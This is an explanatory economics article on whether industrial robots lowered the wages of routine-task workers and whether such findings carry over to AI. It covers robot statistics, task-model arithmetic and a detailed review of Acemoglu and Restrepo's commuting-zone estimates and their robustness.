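# Wage Effects of Industrial Robots on Routine-Task Workers, and Whether They Carry Over to AI

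## Industrial robots, routine tasks and the claim about wages

Industrial robots are programmable machines that weld, paint, assemble and move goods in factories. They spread quickly through car and electronics plants from the 1990s onwards, and economists have since tried to measure what happened to the pay of the people who used to do that work. Most of this research concerns routine tasks, which follow rules explicit enough for a machine or computer program to carry out. The best-known studies of the United States find that robots lowered wages. Several European studies find small or offsetting effects, and when researchers pool the estimates from many studies, the average is close to zero.

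The question has drawn new attention because artificial intelligence (AI) software can now write text and computer code, answer customers and analyse documents. The argument is that if robots lowered the pay of welders and assemblers, AI will do the same to clerks and programmers. Economists narrowly define terms in both parts of this argument, starting with "robot".

### What counts as an industrial robot

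Much of the research relies on robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's association, which collects them from robot makers and national associations. The IFR follows the international standards body ISO in defining an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three axes, or directions of movement, that users can program, for use in industrial automation. *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's statistical yearbook (Müller, 2025), explains that "automatically controlled" means the machine follows a stored program rather than an operator's joystick or buttons. "Reprogrammable" means that users can change its movements without altering the mechanism, and "multipurpose" means that they can adapt it to a different application, with mechanical changes if necessary. A manipulator is a set of segments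 that turn or slide against one another, usually forming an arm, and does not include the gripper or welding torch at its end.

Industrial robots handle materials, tend other machines, weld, solder, paint, apply glue, cut, grind, assemble and package. Collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, also count. They made up 9.9% of the robots that factories installed in 2022, according to the IFR's *industrial robots* page.

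The definition excludes much labour-saving machinery. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), the most cited study of robots and American wages, lists textile looms, elevators, cranes and conveyor belts as examples. Such machines serve a single purpose, cannot be reprogrammed for other tasks, or need a human operator. The IFR also leaves out automated warehouse storage systems and most equipment that a special machine controls, such as dedicated devices for placing components on circuit boards. It counts wheeled robots that carry goods around a plant separately, as service robots. If a firm mounts an arm on one, only the arm counts as an industrial robot.

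Because of these exclusions, a factory can automate a job without adding a robot to the statistics, and office software never appears in them. Studies of robots and wages therefore cover only one kind of automation, which economists chose partly because the definition lets them compare countries and years.

### How many robots there are, and where

About 5 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, 11% more than in 2024. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%. The United States, where the best-known wage estimates come from, was second with almost 38,500, or about 6%, ahead of Japan, South Korea and Germany. The IFR forecasts 655,000 installations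 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

Outside Japan, whose robot association reports its own number, the IFR estimates the stock of robots by adding up the installations of the past 12 years, assuming that every robot leaves service after 12 years. Müller reports that a pilot study in 2000 suggested a working life closer to 15 years, while some of the cheap models now on sale may last less than five.

Robots cluster in a few industries. When Acemoglu and Restrepo wrote, car makers used 38% of existing robots, electronics firms 15%, plastics and chemicals firms 10% and makers of metal products 7%. Of the robots that factories installed in 2024, Müller assigns 24% to electronics, 23% to cars, 16% to metal and machinery and 5% to plastics and chemicals. These shares are not strictly comparable, since the first set describes the stock of robots and the second a single year's purchases, but the car industry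 no longer dominates. In China, electronics firms installed 96,400 robots in 2025, car makers 78,900 and metal and machinery firms 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), which cites the IFR's latest yearbook. Nobody recorded the customer's industry for 14% of the 2024 installations, which complicates research because economists commonly estimate how many robots a region has from the industries located there.

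Researchers usually divide the number of robots by the number of workers, and the result depends heavily on which workers they count. In November 2026 the IFR (2026) put the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, with 469 in Germany and 1,066 in South Korea. It called the average a new peak, although Müller had given 177 for 2024. The discrepancy probably arises because the IFR revises its densities when late employment data arrive. Acemoglu and Restrepo divide by workers in all industries. On that basis the United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, and western Europe added 1.6. These figures are much smaller than South Korea's partly because most of the workers counted don't work in factories.

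### Routine tasks and the people who do them

Work is "routine" here if someone can set out its steps in enough detail for a machine to carry them out, a meaning the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane popularized in 2003. It doesn't depend on how difficult the work is or how much schooling it requires. Bookkeeping is routine because its rules fit into a program, even though it takes training, while cleaning a hotel room takes less training but was hard to automate because every guest leaves a different mess, and for decades nobody could write out the steps.

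Some routine tasks are manual, such as spot welding or packing boxes of one size, and others are clerical, such as keeping accounts or typing up forms. Industrial robots do only the manual ones, while ordinary computers took over much of the clerical work. A study of "routine workers" may therefore include many people whom no robot arm could have replaced, and a fall in their pay may have causes other than robots.

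American researchers identify routine occupations using government databases that describe and rate the content of jobs. The scheme that Daron Acemoglu and Autor published in 2011 combines ratings such as how repetitive a job is, how exact the worker must be, and how far a machine sets the pace. Researchers who use it label the highest-scoring third of US occupations in 1980 as routine.

The one-third cut-off is a convention, and an occupation just above it may differ little from one just below. The label also covers the whole occupation, although every job mixes tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, spends part of the day phoning clients about missing invoices. The choice of 1980 is better justified. Acemoglu and Restrepo date the fourfold rise in the American and western European robot stock to 1993 to 2007, so a ranking from 1980 cannot reflect the later effects of robots on those jobs.

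Routine occupations include machine operators, assemblers, welders and packers in factories, and bookkeepers, payroll clerks and typists in offices. In the United States in 1980, men held most of the factory jobs and women most of the clerical ones, and few people in either had a college degree. Many of these jobs paid more than cleaning or kitchen work but less than managerial or professional work.

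A routine-task specialist is a worker who earns an above-average share of his or her pay in routine occupations. Economists generally apply the term to groups, defined for instance by sex, age and education. If Americans as a whole earned 35 cents of every wage dollar in routine occupations, and men of a certain age without a high school diploma earned 50, those men would be specialists as a group, even though some of them did non-routine work such as driving buses. Defining specialists by group lets researchers account for people who change occupation when their jobs disappear. A study that looked only at those still working as welders would miss everyone who had left the trade.

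### Which wage?

Claims about robots and "wages" can refer to at least five different quantities, which need not move together. For example, in a hypothetical town of 100 workers, 40 operate machines for $20 an hour and 60 do other work for $30. Ten years after the factory bought robots, operators earn $25 and the others $39, while prices have risen by 20%.

The average wage has risen from $26 to $33.40, a gain of about 7% after adjusting for prices. The operators' real (price-adjusted) wage has also risen, by about 4%, since $25 now buys what $20.83 bought before. But their relative wage, meaning their pay compared with that of other workers, has fallen from 67% of what the others earn to 64%. A report that routine workers in this town "lost out" and a report that they "gained" could therefore both be accurate.

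Studies of exposed areas instead compare wages in places with more and less exposure to robots. An area's exposure is the robot adoption that researchers predict from its initial mix of industries and from how fast each industry adopted robots elsewhere. If real wages rose by 7% in a town with robots and by 10% in a similar town without them, the estimate will be that robots reduced wages by about 3%, even if nobody in the robot town took a pay cut. The comparison also misses any benefit that both towns share, such as cheaper cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo use a model to try to add such benefits back, and their estimate of the wage loss from one more robot per thousand workers shrinks from 0.77% for the local area to 0.42% for the country.

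None of these four quantities tracks individual workers over time. Suppose ten of the forty operators lost their jobs. The average wage of people still at work would rise from $33.40 to $34.33, because ten of the lower-paid workers would no longer be counted. Meanwhile, a displaced worker's earnings over a year, including the months without work, could have fallen to a fraction of what they were. To measure that loss, researchers need records that track the same people from one employer to the next.

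### The claim in dispute

The claim is that because industrial robots cut the pay of workers who specialize in routine tasks, AI will cut the pay of workers whose tasks it can do.

In this literature, a wage "cut" means that pay is lower than it would have been without the robots. A worker's pay can rise every year and still have been cut in this sense, so without a comparison group, wage statistics cannot show whether robots cut pay. The claim about robots has a weaker version, that routine-task specialists fell behind other workers, and a stronger one, that their real pay ended up lower than it would have been without robots. Evidence for the weaker version does not by itself establish the stronger one, and people who quote the research often do not specify which they mean.

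Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, a paper on AI and education, cites *Robots and Jobs* for "significant wage losses borne by routine task specialists". Peterson then concludes, from this and from studies of which jobs AI could affect, that "AI capital exerts downward wage pressure on automatable skills", while it may raise the value of skills that complement it. Peterson's model relies on this conclusion. It describes a school system that adopts AI because AI makes certain skills easier to teach, unaware that AI will later lower the pay for those skills. The school system therefore trains pupils for work that is losing its value.

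The claims about robots and AI both rest on the idea that a machine that takes over a task, whether a robot or an AI program, lowers demand for the workers who did it. Economists call this the displacement effect. They weigh it against the productivity effect, in which automation lowers costs and raises output, increasing demand for labour in the remaining tasks. Applying the findings on robots to AI means assuming that the balance between the two effects will be roughly the same for AI as it was for robots.

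The two steps are also separate, since someone could accept that robots hurt welders but doubt that AI will hurt accountants, or could expect AI to lower clerical pay on evidence unrelated to robots. The workers differ too. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that the job losses from robots are concentrated in routine manual, blue-collar and assembly work, whereas the patent-based measures that Peterson cites place the tasks most exposed to AI in clerical, administrative and some analytical occupations.

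## How automation can lower or raise wages in theory

The displacement effect lowers wages and the productivity effect raises them. Economists use a task model to work out which is larger. The model treats production as a list of tasks, each of which a firm can give to a worker or, where the technology exists, to a machine. In the simplest version, changing only the assumption about how easily firms can get more machines turns a wage loss into a wage gain.

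### The task model

Suppose that output requires many tasks, such as cutting, welding, packing and keeping the accounts, ordered from 0 to 1 so that machines can do every task up to a point I and only people can do the rest. For each task that a machine could do, the firm chooses whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine. The cost of using a worker is the hourly wage divided by the amount of the task the worker completes in an hour. The cost of using a machine is its hourly rental price divided by its hourly output. Automation means that engineers find a way to mechanize the next tasks in the order, which raises I.

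One more assumption keeps the algebra short: every task takes the same share of total spending, whatever it costs. If machines do 40% of the tasks, 40% of income goes to the owners of machines and 60% to workers. Write Y for output, L for the number of workers and W for the wage. Workers' total pay is then WL = (1 − I)Y, which gives

W = (1 − I)Y/L

W is a real wage because the model measures it in units of output. Automation lowers W by shrinking 1 − I, the share of tasks left to workers (the displacement effect), and raises it by increasing Y (the productivity effect). Caselli and Manning's *Robot Arithmetic* (2017) describes how the productivity effect reaches workers: firms replace people only if doing so lowers costs, lower costs bring lower prices, and customers spend the savings on other goods and services, which require workers to produce.

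If the economy has a fixed number of workers and machines, a small rise in automation, dI, changes the wage by

change in ln W = ln(cost of labour ÷ cost of machine) × dI − dI/(1 − I)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a small change in the ln of a quantity is close to the percentage change in that quantity. The first term is the gain in output. When a task switches to a machine, the same spending buys more of that task, in proportion to how much cheaper the machine is. The existing machines spread over more tasks while workers crowd into fewer, but these two effects on output cancel to a first approximation. The second term is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that workers do.

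For example, suppose workers do 60% of tasks, and firms automate another 2% of all tasks with machines that do them for 30% less. The productivity effect raises the wage by ln(1/0.7) × 0.02, or about 0.7%, and the displacement effect lowers it by 0.02/0.6, or about 3.3%. Overall, the wage falls by about 2.6%.

### When firms can get more machines

In that example, firms want machines for the newly automated tasks, but the number of machines cannot grow, so firms bid up the rental price by 5.7%. Machine owners receive the whole gain in output and some of what workers used to earn.

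If savers instead finance as many new machines as firms want at the old rate of return, the stock of machines grows by about 9.5%, and output rises by 4.5% instead of 0.7%. Labour's share of income still falls from 60% to 58%, so the displacement effect is still 3.3%, but the wage rises by about 1.2%.

Caselli and Manning prove that this result doesn't depend on the simple model. They assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, that firms compete perfectly, and that the interest rate stays constant. The proof is short when there is one good and one kind of worker. Workers receive whatever output remains after firms pay for materials and capital. A better technology raises output. It may also lead firms to buy more machines and materials, but firms buy these up to the point where the last one adds exactly what it costs, so the extra purchases don't change what remains for workers. Workers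 therefore receive the full gain from the technology.

If the return on capital rises, workers get the gain from the technology minus the extra payments to owners of the existing capital. In the worked example, the technology adds 0.7% to output, but a 5.7% rise in the price of machines, which take 40% of income, raises payments to their owners by 2.3% of output. Workers therefore lose 1.6% of output, or 2.6% of their pay. They would break even if the price of machines rose by only 1.8%, which would require the stock of machines to grow by about 6.5%.

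So the disagreement is over how readily the supply of capital responds. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason for a lasting rise in interest rates. In standard models the rate depends on how impatient people are and how fast the economy grows, and new technology has no obvious effect on impatience. However, their proof compares economies that have finished adjusting and have zero growth, so it doesn't cover the years when firms are still building the machines, or an economy in which technology keeps speeding up growth. Slides from 2018 in the Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact* add that if capital is slow to expand and wages fall, the cause is too little investment, whereas people who worry about robots usually fear too much investment.

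Acemoglu and Restrepo make less optimistic assumptions in *Robots and Jobs*. In their model, the price of robots can rise as an area buys more of them, because about two-thirds of a robot's cost goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it, and training more of them takes time. Their basic version also holds all other capital fixed. Tasks within an industry combine in fixed proportions, so firms cannot substitute a cheaper task for a more expensive one.

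Their formula again has a displacement term and a productivity term, plus a smaller one because people who become richer may choose to work less. If we ignore that smaller term, assume robots are available at a constant price and start from an economy without any, wages rise only when the percentage cost saving exceeds the share of income that goes to other capital, such as buildings and conventional machinery. With that share at one third, robots that are 30% cheaper than workers lower wages very slightly, and robots that are 40% cheaper raise them. Owners of the other capital take part of the gain because their capital is scarce while robots are plentiful.

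Anything else in fixed supply could play the same role. Caselli and Manning give the example of a rare earth that robot makers need, whose owners could end up with the benefits. Firms with market power could also keep the savings by raising their profit margins. In the worked example with plentiful capital, a 0.7% rise in the ratio of prices to costs would cancel the wage gain.

Automation is only one kind of technical change. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, wages always rise when firms add more ordinary capital or when existing robots get better at tasks they already do, because neither change takes a task away from a worker. In the simple model, too, if the machines that do 40% of tasks become 10% more productive, the wage rises by about 4%. Two robots that look identical in the statistics can therefore have opposite effects on pay if one replaces a welder and the other replaces an older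 robot.

### Several kinds of worker

In a model with only one kind of worker, all workers gain or lose together. An example with three groups shows how routine-task specialists can lose while the average worker gains. Labour receives 60% of national income. Routine specialists, who operate and tend machines, earn 20% of national income, drivers, cleaners and warehouse workers earn 10%, and professionals earn 30%. Firms again automate 2% of all tasks at a saving of 30%, but routine specialists previously did all of those tasks. Capital is available at a constant price.

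The routine specialists lose a tenth of their tasks, which lowers their wage by 10%. The 4.5% rise in output offsets part of that, leaving their wage 5.5% lower. The other groups lose no tasks and gain the full 4.5%. Average pay across all workers rises by 1.2%, as before.

However, some displaced workers move into other jobs. A machine operator who loses a job may drive a van or work in a warehouse, and will accept somewhat less than the going rate to get hired. Economists call the resulting downward pressure on pay in other jobs ripple effects. For example, routine specialists might take over tasks from drivers, cleaners and warehouse workers equal to a quarter of those they lost to automation.

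| Group | Share of national income | Wage change if nobody switches tasks | Wage change with ripple effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine specialists | 20% | −5.5% | −3.0% |
| Drivers, cleaners, warehouse workers | 10% | +4.5% | −0.5% |
| Professionals | 30% | +4.5% | +4.5% |
| All workers | 60% | +1.2% | +1.2% |

The drivers' pay falls although no machine took over any of their tasks. Ripple effects leave the average unchanged but shift part of the loss from the workers whom machines replaced to those who compete with them for other work. Comparing welders with drivers would therefore understate the welders' loss, because the drivers lost pay too. Measuring the whole effect requires knowing which groups compete with one another and how many tasks each group lost directly, which Acemoglu and Restrepo's later measure of task displacement records.

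In the extreme case, workers move between occupations so freely that relative wages never change. All wages then rise or fall together, and Caselli and Manning show that under their assumptions every worker gains. They consider this a fair approximation because, over time, employment in different occupations has changed enormously while relative wages have changed only modestly. But they are describing people who choose an occupation at the start of a career. The column without switching may be more accurate for a fifty-year-old assembler, who has already chosen.

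Where workers cannot move, Caselli and Manning reach a weaker result that covers many kinds of labour and many goods. The average real wage rises as long as investment goods, such as machinery, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data suggest that they have become cheaper. In an example where this condition fails, a new technology makes capital much more useful for producing consumer goods but doesn't help produce more capital. The price of machinery rises, and the average wage can fall.

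Even then, Caselli and Manning prove in their 2017 paper that at least one kind of worker must gain. In the published version, *Robot arithmetic* (2019), they say more cautiously that new technology is "unlikely to cause wages for all workers to fall". Most workers could still lose, and some could find no demand for their labour at any wage. They point out that a government could tax the winners and compensate the losers without taxing robots, though they concede that the politics may be difficult, especially if the winners and losers live in different countries.

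All of these results depend on labour being scarce. If machines could do everything people can do, at least as well, and firms could build as many as they liked, the proof would no longer apply. Caselli and Manning's equations then give a wage of zero and, with perfect competition, a price of zero for all goods. They call this total abundance and say their method is not suited to studying it.

### New tasks

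The analysis so far assumes that machines take over more of a fixed list of tasks. If nothing else changed, each round of automation would shrink labour's share of income, and displacement would lower wages by more each time. Automating 2% of all tasks lowers the wage through displacement by 3.3% when workers do 60% of tasks, but by 6.7% when they do 30%.

The list of tasks also grows as new technology creates work, such as programming, installing and maintaining welding robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the resulting rise in demand for labour the reinstatement effect. In their model, it always raises both labour demand and labour's share of income. In the worked example, if customers moved 2% of their spending from tasks that machines do to new tasks that only people can do, labour's share would return to 60%. This would cancel the displacement effect,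 and even with a fixed stock of machines the wage would end up at least 0.7% higher than before.

New tasks don't necessarily help the people automation displaced. In the example with three groups, if all the new tasks went to professionals, the average wage would recover, but the routine specialists would still have lost a tenth of their work.

Whether new tasks keep pace with automation is an empirical question. Using data on American industries, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth over the three decades before their 2019 paper to weaker reinstatement, slower productivity growth and faster displacement, especially in manufacturing. *A Task Based Approach to Inequality* (2024) likewise links the fall in labour's share and the rising demand for skills to faster automation and slower progress in technologies that complement people. Industry data do not show displacement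 or reinstatement directly, so economists infer them largely from changes in labour's share, which other factors also affect. If firms raised their profit margins, for instance, labour's share would fall even if machines replaced no one.

### Machines that save little

A firm automates a task once a machine can do it for less than a worker, even if the saving is small. The displacement effect is the same whether the saving is small or large, because the worker loses the whole task either way. The productivity effect depends on the saving, so it is close to zero when the saving is small. The table below applies the formulas to the example with one kind of worker, again with 2% of tasks newly automated.

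| Saving from using the machine | Wage change, fixed stock of machines | Wage change, machines at a constant price |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.2% | +0.2% |
| 30% | −2.6% | +1.2% |
| 50% | −1.9% | +2.3% |
| 80% | −0.1% | +5.4% |
| 90% | +1.3% | +7.7% |

With a fixed stock of machines, the wage rises only if the machine does the task for less than about a fifth of what the worker costs. With plentiful machines, the average wage never falls, but a small saving can still hurt some workers. In the three-group example, if nobody switches tasks, routine specialists' wages fall 6.5% when machines cut the cost of the task by 5%, and 5.5% when they cut it by 30%. That group breaks even only when the saving reaches about 86%.

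Economists sometimes call machines that bring only small savings "so-so" technologies. In this model, a so-so machine takes away as much work as one that far outperforms people, but it produces much smaller gains with which to compensate anyone. It can therefore be worse for workers than the highly capable machines people commonly fear.

### What the model leaves to measurement

In the model, robots can lower or raise wages, depending on how much they cut costs, how quickly capital expands, how easily displaced workers move and how many new tasks appear. Economists can observe none of these well. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's equations, however, the change in an area's wages is proportional to its exposure to robots, so researchers can estimate the combined effect by comparing areas, without knowing the size of each part.

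These comparisons miss any costs that towns share, as well as shared benefits such as cheaper goods. If American robot purchases raised the cost of finance across the country, workers in towns without robots would lose too, and the difference between towns would not reflect that shared loss. The two omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions.

Estimates of the average wage can also hide large changes in the wages of particular groups. In the three-group example, suppose the stock of machines grows by 6.5%, which is between the fixed and plentiful cases, and nobody switches tasks. The average wage doesn't change, but routine specialists' wages fall by 6.7% and everyone else's rise by 3.3%.

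## Wages in US local labour markets with more robots

*Robots and Jobs* is the most influential comparison of areas. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the continental United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work, and found that between 1990 and 2007 hourly wages grew more slowly in zones whose industries were taking up robots. In their main local estimate, one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.77%, or about $385 a year for someone earning $50,000.

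### Predicting which zones got robots

The IFR records robots by country and industry but not by town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to predict how many each zone acquired. They used 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing, and calculated

exposure of zone c = Σ (share of zone c's workers in industry i) × (robot penetration of industry i)

where Σ means adding up over all the industries. Penetration measures how far an industry's robots increased beyond what it needed to keep pace with its own output:

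penetration = (M₂₀₀₇ − M₁₉₉₃)/L − g × M₁₉₉₃/L

M is the number of robots, L is the number of workers in 1990, in thousands, and g is the growth of output between 1993 and 2007. The second term adjusts for output growth, because a factory that doubles both its output and its robots has not moved any task from people to machines. It matters little in practice, since the unadjusted increase in robots per worker accounts for 96% of the variation between industries.

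Suppose that car makers employed 100,000 people in 1990 and increased their robots from 2,000 to 9,000 while output grew by 50%. They added 70 robots per thousand workers, of which 10 were needed to keep pace with output, so penetration is 60. Suppose also that penetration in services is 0.1. A zone with 5% of its workers in car plants and 95% in services has an exposure of 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 3.1 robots per thousand workers. A zone with 1% in car plants and 99% in services has an exposure of 0.7. Neither figure depends on how many robots employers in the zone bought.

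Actual exposure was 0.27 to 0.67 robots per thousand workers in much of the country, but two to five in parts of Kentucky, Tennessee and Virginia, and five to ten in parts of Texas and the old industrial belt around the Great Lakes. Exposure in Pittsburgh, at the 75th percentile, was about one robot per thousand workers higher than in Omaha, at the 25th.

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured penetration in Europe rather than in the United States because American robot purchases and wages could be linked for reasons other than the effect of robots on pay. American car makers might have bought robots because their unions had won higher pay, and a recession in Detroit would have affected both wages and robot purchases there. They averaged penetration over Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were all ahead of the United States in robotics. If Italian and Swedish car plants were adding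 robots at the same time as American ones, the cause was more likely to be better robots than anything particular to Detroit. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that it might be a poor guide to American factories. They also used each zone's industry shares from 1970, so that job losses from early robots could not affect the measure.

Exposure is a prediction, so it needs some check against actual robots. Zones with higher exposure have more integrators, the companies that install and program robots.

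### The local estimate

For each zone, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated average hourly wages in 250 groups defined by sex, age, education and race. Following the same groups over time keeps the average from rising merely because younger or less educated people lost their jobs. But it doesn't correct for differences within a group. If employers laid off the lowest-paid high school graduates in their forties, that group's average would still rise, and the estimate would understate the wage loss.

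They then related each group's wage growth to the zone's exposure. With only region held constant, an increase in exposure of one robot per thousand workers was associated with 1.22% lower wages. The estimate fell to 1.02% when they added the zone's population characteristics and to 0.87% when they added its dependence on manufacturing. Adding competition from Chinese imports and the share of routine jobs barely changed it, to 0.88%. More than a quarter of the first estimate therefore reflected other differences between zones. The standard error, which measures uncertainty due to chance, is 0.13 points, so the plausible range is about 0.6% to 1.1%.

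The 0.88% fall in wages is for each robot predicted from European adoption. The US added about 1.15 robots for each one predicted, so the fall per American robot is 0.88 ÷ 1.15, or 0.77%. By the same calculation, the share of the population with a private-sector job falls by 0.39 percentage points, which amounts to about six jobs lost per robot. Economists have since applied this research design to other countries, including Germany.

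House prices and rents also fell in exposed zones, so workers whose pay lagged by 0.77% lost somewhat less than that in living standards, unless they owned a house there.

### From 0.77% to 0.42%

The 0.77% is a difference between places, so it leaves out benefits those places share, such as cheaper cars. It also leaves out the extra income of people who own robots or the firms that use them. These owners live all over the country and spend part of that income on local services, which raises demand for workers where they live.

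To add these gains back, Acemoglu and Restrepo built a model in which zones trade with one another. They took several values from other research, for example that a robot cuts the cost of a task by 30% and does the work of three people. They then set how steeply the price of robot services rises as a zone buys more, and how strongly people's willingness to work responds to pay, so that the model reproduced the local losses in jobs and wages. In the model, one more robot per thousand workers lowers wages across the country by 0.42% and the employment share by 0.2 percentage points. It raises productivity in traded goods by 0.33% and income from capital by 1.87%.

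The local figure of 0.77% is an estimate from data, while the national figure of 0.42% is a result of the model. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution with the national figure, although they report that reasonable changes to their assumptions do not alter it much. The model assumes that conventional capital can move between zones but that its national total does not grow in response to robots. If investment did respond, as Caselli and Manning expect, wages would rise everywhere, and comparing zones could not detect the increase.

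Some sources also cite an older range of 0.25% to 0.5%, from Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2017 draft.

The national effect on wages over this period was small because the United States added only about one robot per thousand workers. The losses were larger in a few places. Detroit's exposure exceeded that of West Palm Beach, Florida, by about nine robots per thousand workers. If each additional robot per thousand workers lowers wage growth by 0.88%, that corresponds to a gap in wage growth of about 8%.

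### Whose pay fell

Peterson cites *Robots and Jobs* for wage losses among routine-task specialists, but the article's estimates by occupation cover jobs, not wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo find the heaviest job losses among routine manual and blue-collar workers, such as machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders. No other occupation gained jobs to offset these losses, at least within the same commuting zone.

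Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate wage effects by education and by wage level. Pay fell for people without a high school diploma, high school graduates, people with some college, and people with a college or professional degree. Even people with a master's degree or doctorate did not gain, which surprised them. They suggest that local services needed fewer highly educated workers once people in the area had less to spend, and that industrial robots, unlike computers, don't make such workers more productive.

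The estimates by wage level compare percentiles of the wage distribution, such as the 20th, the wage that a fifth of workers earn less than. Across all workers, exposure to robots significantly lowered wages below the 35th percentile. Among workers without a college degree, the losses extended up to the 85th percentile, while among graduates they were limited to the bottom 15%.

Low-paid and middle-paid workers without degrees include most welders and assemblers, but also cleaners, shop assistants and builders, who lost work as well. Manufacturing accounts for only 0.16 points of the 0.45-point fall in the employment share associated with one more robot of exposure. Most of the rest came from construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less money. Men lost more jobs than women overall, mainly in manufacturing, while women lost jobs mainly in other sectors.

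The article therefore shows job losses concentrated among routine manual workers, and wage losses concentrated in the lower and middle parts of the pay scale. Many of the people whose pay fell were probably routine workers, but the data do not distinguish a welder whose pay fell because a robot could weld from a shop assistant whose pay fell because welders were spending less.

The wage figures also leave out people without work. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that about three-quarters of the additional people without work stopped looking for a job, and that more people in zones exposed to robots claimed retirement and disability benefits.

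### Trends before the robots

The comparison would be misleading if wages in exposed zones were already falling behind for other reasons. To check this, Acemoglu and Restrepo related exposure after 1993 to wage growth between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread rapidly. Each additional robot per thousand workers in later exposure was associated with 0.15% higher wage growth in the earlier period, with a standard error of 0.24. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the plausible range of about −0.3% to +0.6% excludes a decline as large as the later one. When they controlled for each group's wage growth before 1990, the estimated wage loss for 1990 to 2007 was 0.91%, almost the same as the original estimate.

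They also split the period into 1990–2000 and 2000–2007 and checked whether a zone's wages grew more slowly in the years when its industries added robots faster. This allows for a separate underlying trend in each zone, so a zone's long, steady decline cannot produce the result. The estimated wage loss was larger, at 1.6%.

Checking earlier trends cannot rule out other causes that began after 1990. Falling demand for the products of the industries that adopted robots seems an unlikely cause, because value added (sales minus the cost of purchased inputs) grew faster in those industries while employment fell. Zones exposed to investment in computers and software did not suffer similar wage losses. Production may also have moved within the country, for example from older car plants in the Midwest to newer ones in the South, which national industry figures would not show. Acemoglu and Restrepo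 got similar results when they used industry shares from 1990 instead of 1970, which makes this explanation less likely for moves in the 1970s and 1980s, but not for later ones.

### How much depends on car towns

The share of a zone's workers in the car industry explains 67% of the variation in exposure to robots. Comparing zones with more and fewer robots therefore largely means comparing car-making areas with other places.

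*Bartik Instruments* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift, 2018) shows how to measure how much such an estimate depends on each industry. The estimate equals a weighted average of separate estimates, each using only one industry's share of local employment. The weights, named after the economist Julio Rotemberg, measure each industry's contribution. Suppose cars have a weight of 0.8 and on their own imply a wage loss of 1%, while all other industries together have a weight of 0.2 and imply no loss. The combined estimate is a wage loss of 0.8%, and readers can't tell from that figure alone that it comes entirely from car towns.

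When Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated these weights, the car industry's share ranged from 50% to 90%, depending on which characteristics they held constant. They acknowledge that other changes in car towns during those years may therefore have affected their results.

In response, they divided exposure into a part due to the car industry and a part due to all other industries, and estimated both effects together. The table gives the wage effect of one more robot per thousand workers, with standard errors in brackets. All four rows include the full set of controls.

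| Comparison | Car industry | All other industries |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007, larger zones count for more | −0.91% (0.12) | −0.72% (0.33) |
| 1990–2007, all zones count equally | −0.91% (0.23) | −0.96% (0.38) |
| Two shorter periods, larger zones count for more | −1.49% (0.14) | −1.14% (0.74) |
| Two shorter periods, all zones count equally | −1.74% (0.28) | −1.59% (0.60) |

The estimates for other industries are all negative and close to those for cars, which is the best evidence that the result does not come from car towns alone. But they are much less precise than the estimates for cars. In the first row, the plausible range for other industries runs from a loss of 0.1% to a loss of 1.4%, and in the third row it includes zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that they cannot reject the hypothesis that the two effects are equal, but with estimates this imprecise they could not have rejected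 many other hypotheses either.

Dropping the ten zones with the highest exposure, seven of which are in Michigan, reduces the estimated wage loss only from 0.88% to 0.78% but doubles the standard error.

### How many independent cases there are

The results appear to rest on 722 zones, and the standard errors assume that zones in different states provide independent evidence. However, car towns in Ohio and Tennessee share an industry. If American car makers lose customers to Japanese rivals, wages may fall in both towns, which would then provide closer to one independent observation than two.

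In *Shift-Share Designs* (2019), Adão, Kolesár and Morales kept the actual wages and employment of American commuting zones but replaced the actual changes in each industry with random numbers, which could not have affected either. A standard test should find a significant effect in 5% of such trials, but it did so in up to 55%. To correct this, they proposed larger standard errors that account for the resemblance between places with similar industries.

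Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel argue in *Quasi-experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018) that a researcher can compare towns with and without car plants even if the towns differed in other ways, provided that the industries that adopted robots fastest did so for reasons unrelated to anything else that affected wages where they were located. The units of observation are then industries rather than zones, so there must be many industries, with no single one dominating.

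Acemoglu and Restrepo recalculated their standard errors with Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel's method and found no systematic difference. They suggest this is because they already control for the main things that affected whole industries, such as Chinese imports. This answers the objection that their standard errors were too small, but it is less reassuring about the design as a whole, because the method works best with many industries, while this study has 19 and most of the variation comes from one of them.

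### Doubts about the robot counts

Gaps in the IFR's figures directly affect this estimate. About 30% of robots in the data had no industry attached, so Acemoglu and Restrepo distributed them in the same proportions as the rest. For the United States, the IFR gives no breakdown by industry before 2004, and for years it reported only a total for North America, though the US made up more than 90% of that market. They therefore scaled up American adoption from 2004 to 2007 to represent 14 years. Using the growth of the national total between 1993 and 2004 to fill the gap instead gives a wage loss of 0.80% rather than 0.77%. The estimate of 0.88% avoids the problem because it uses only European robots.

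Each robot also counts equally in the data, whatever its price. Average robot prices ranged from about $44,000 to $88,000 across industries. Weighting industries by the price of their robots did not remove the effect.

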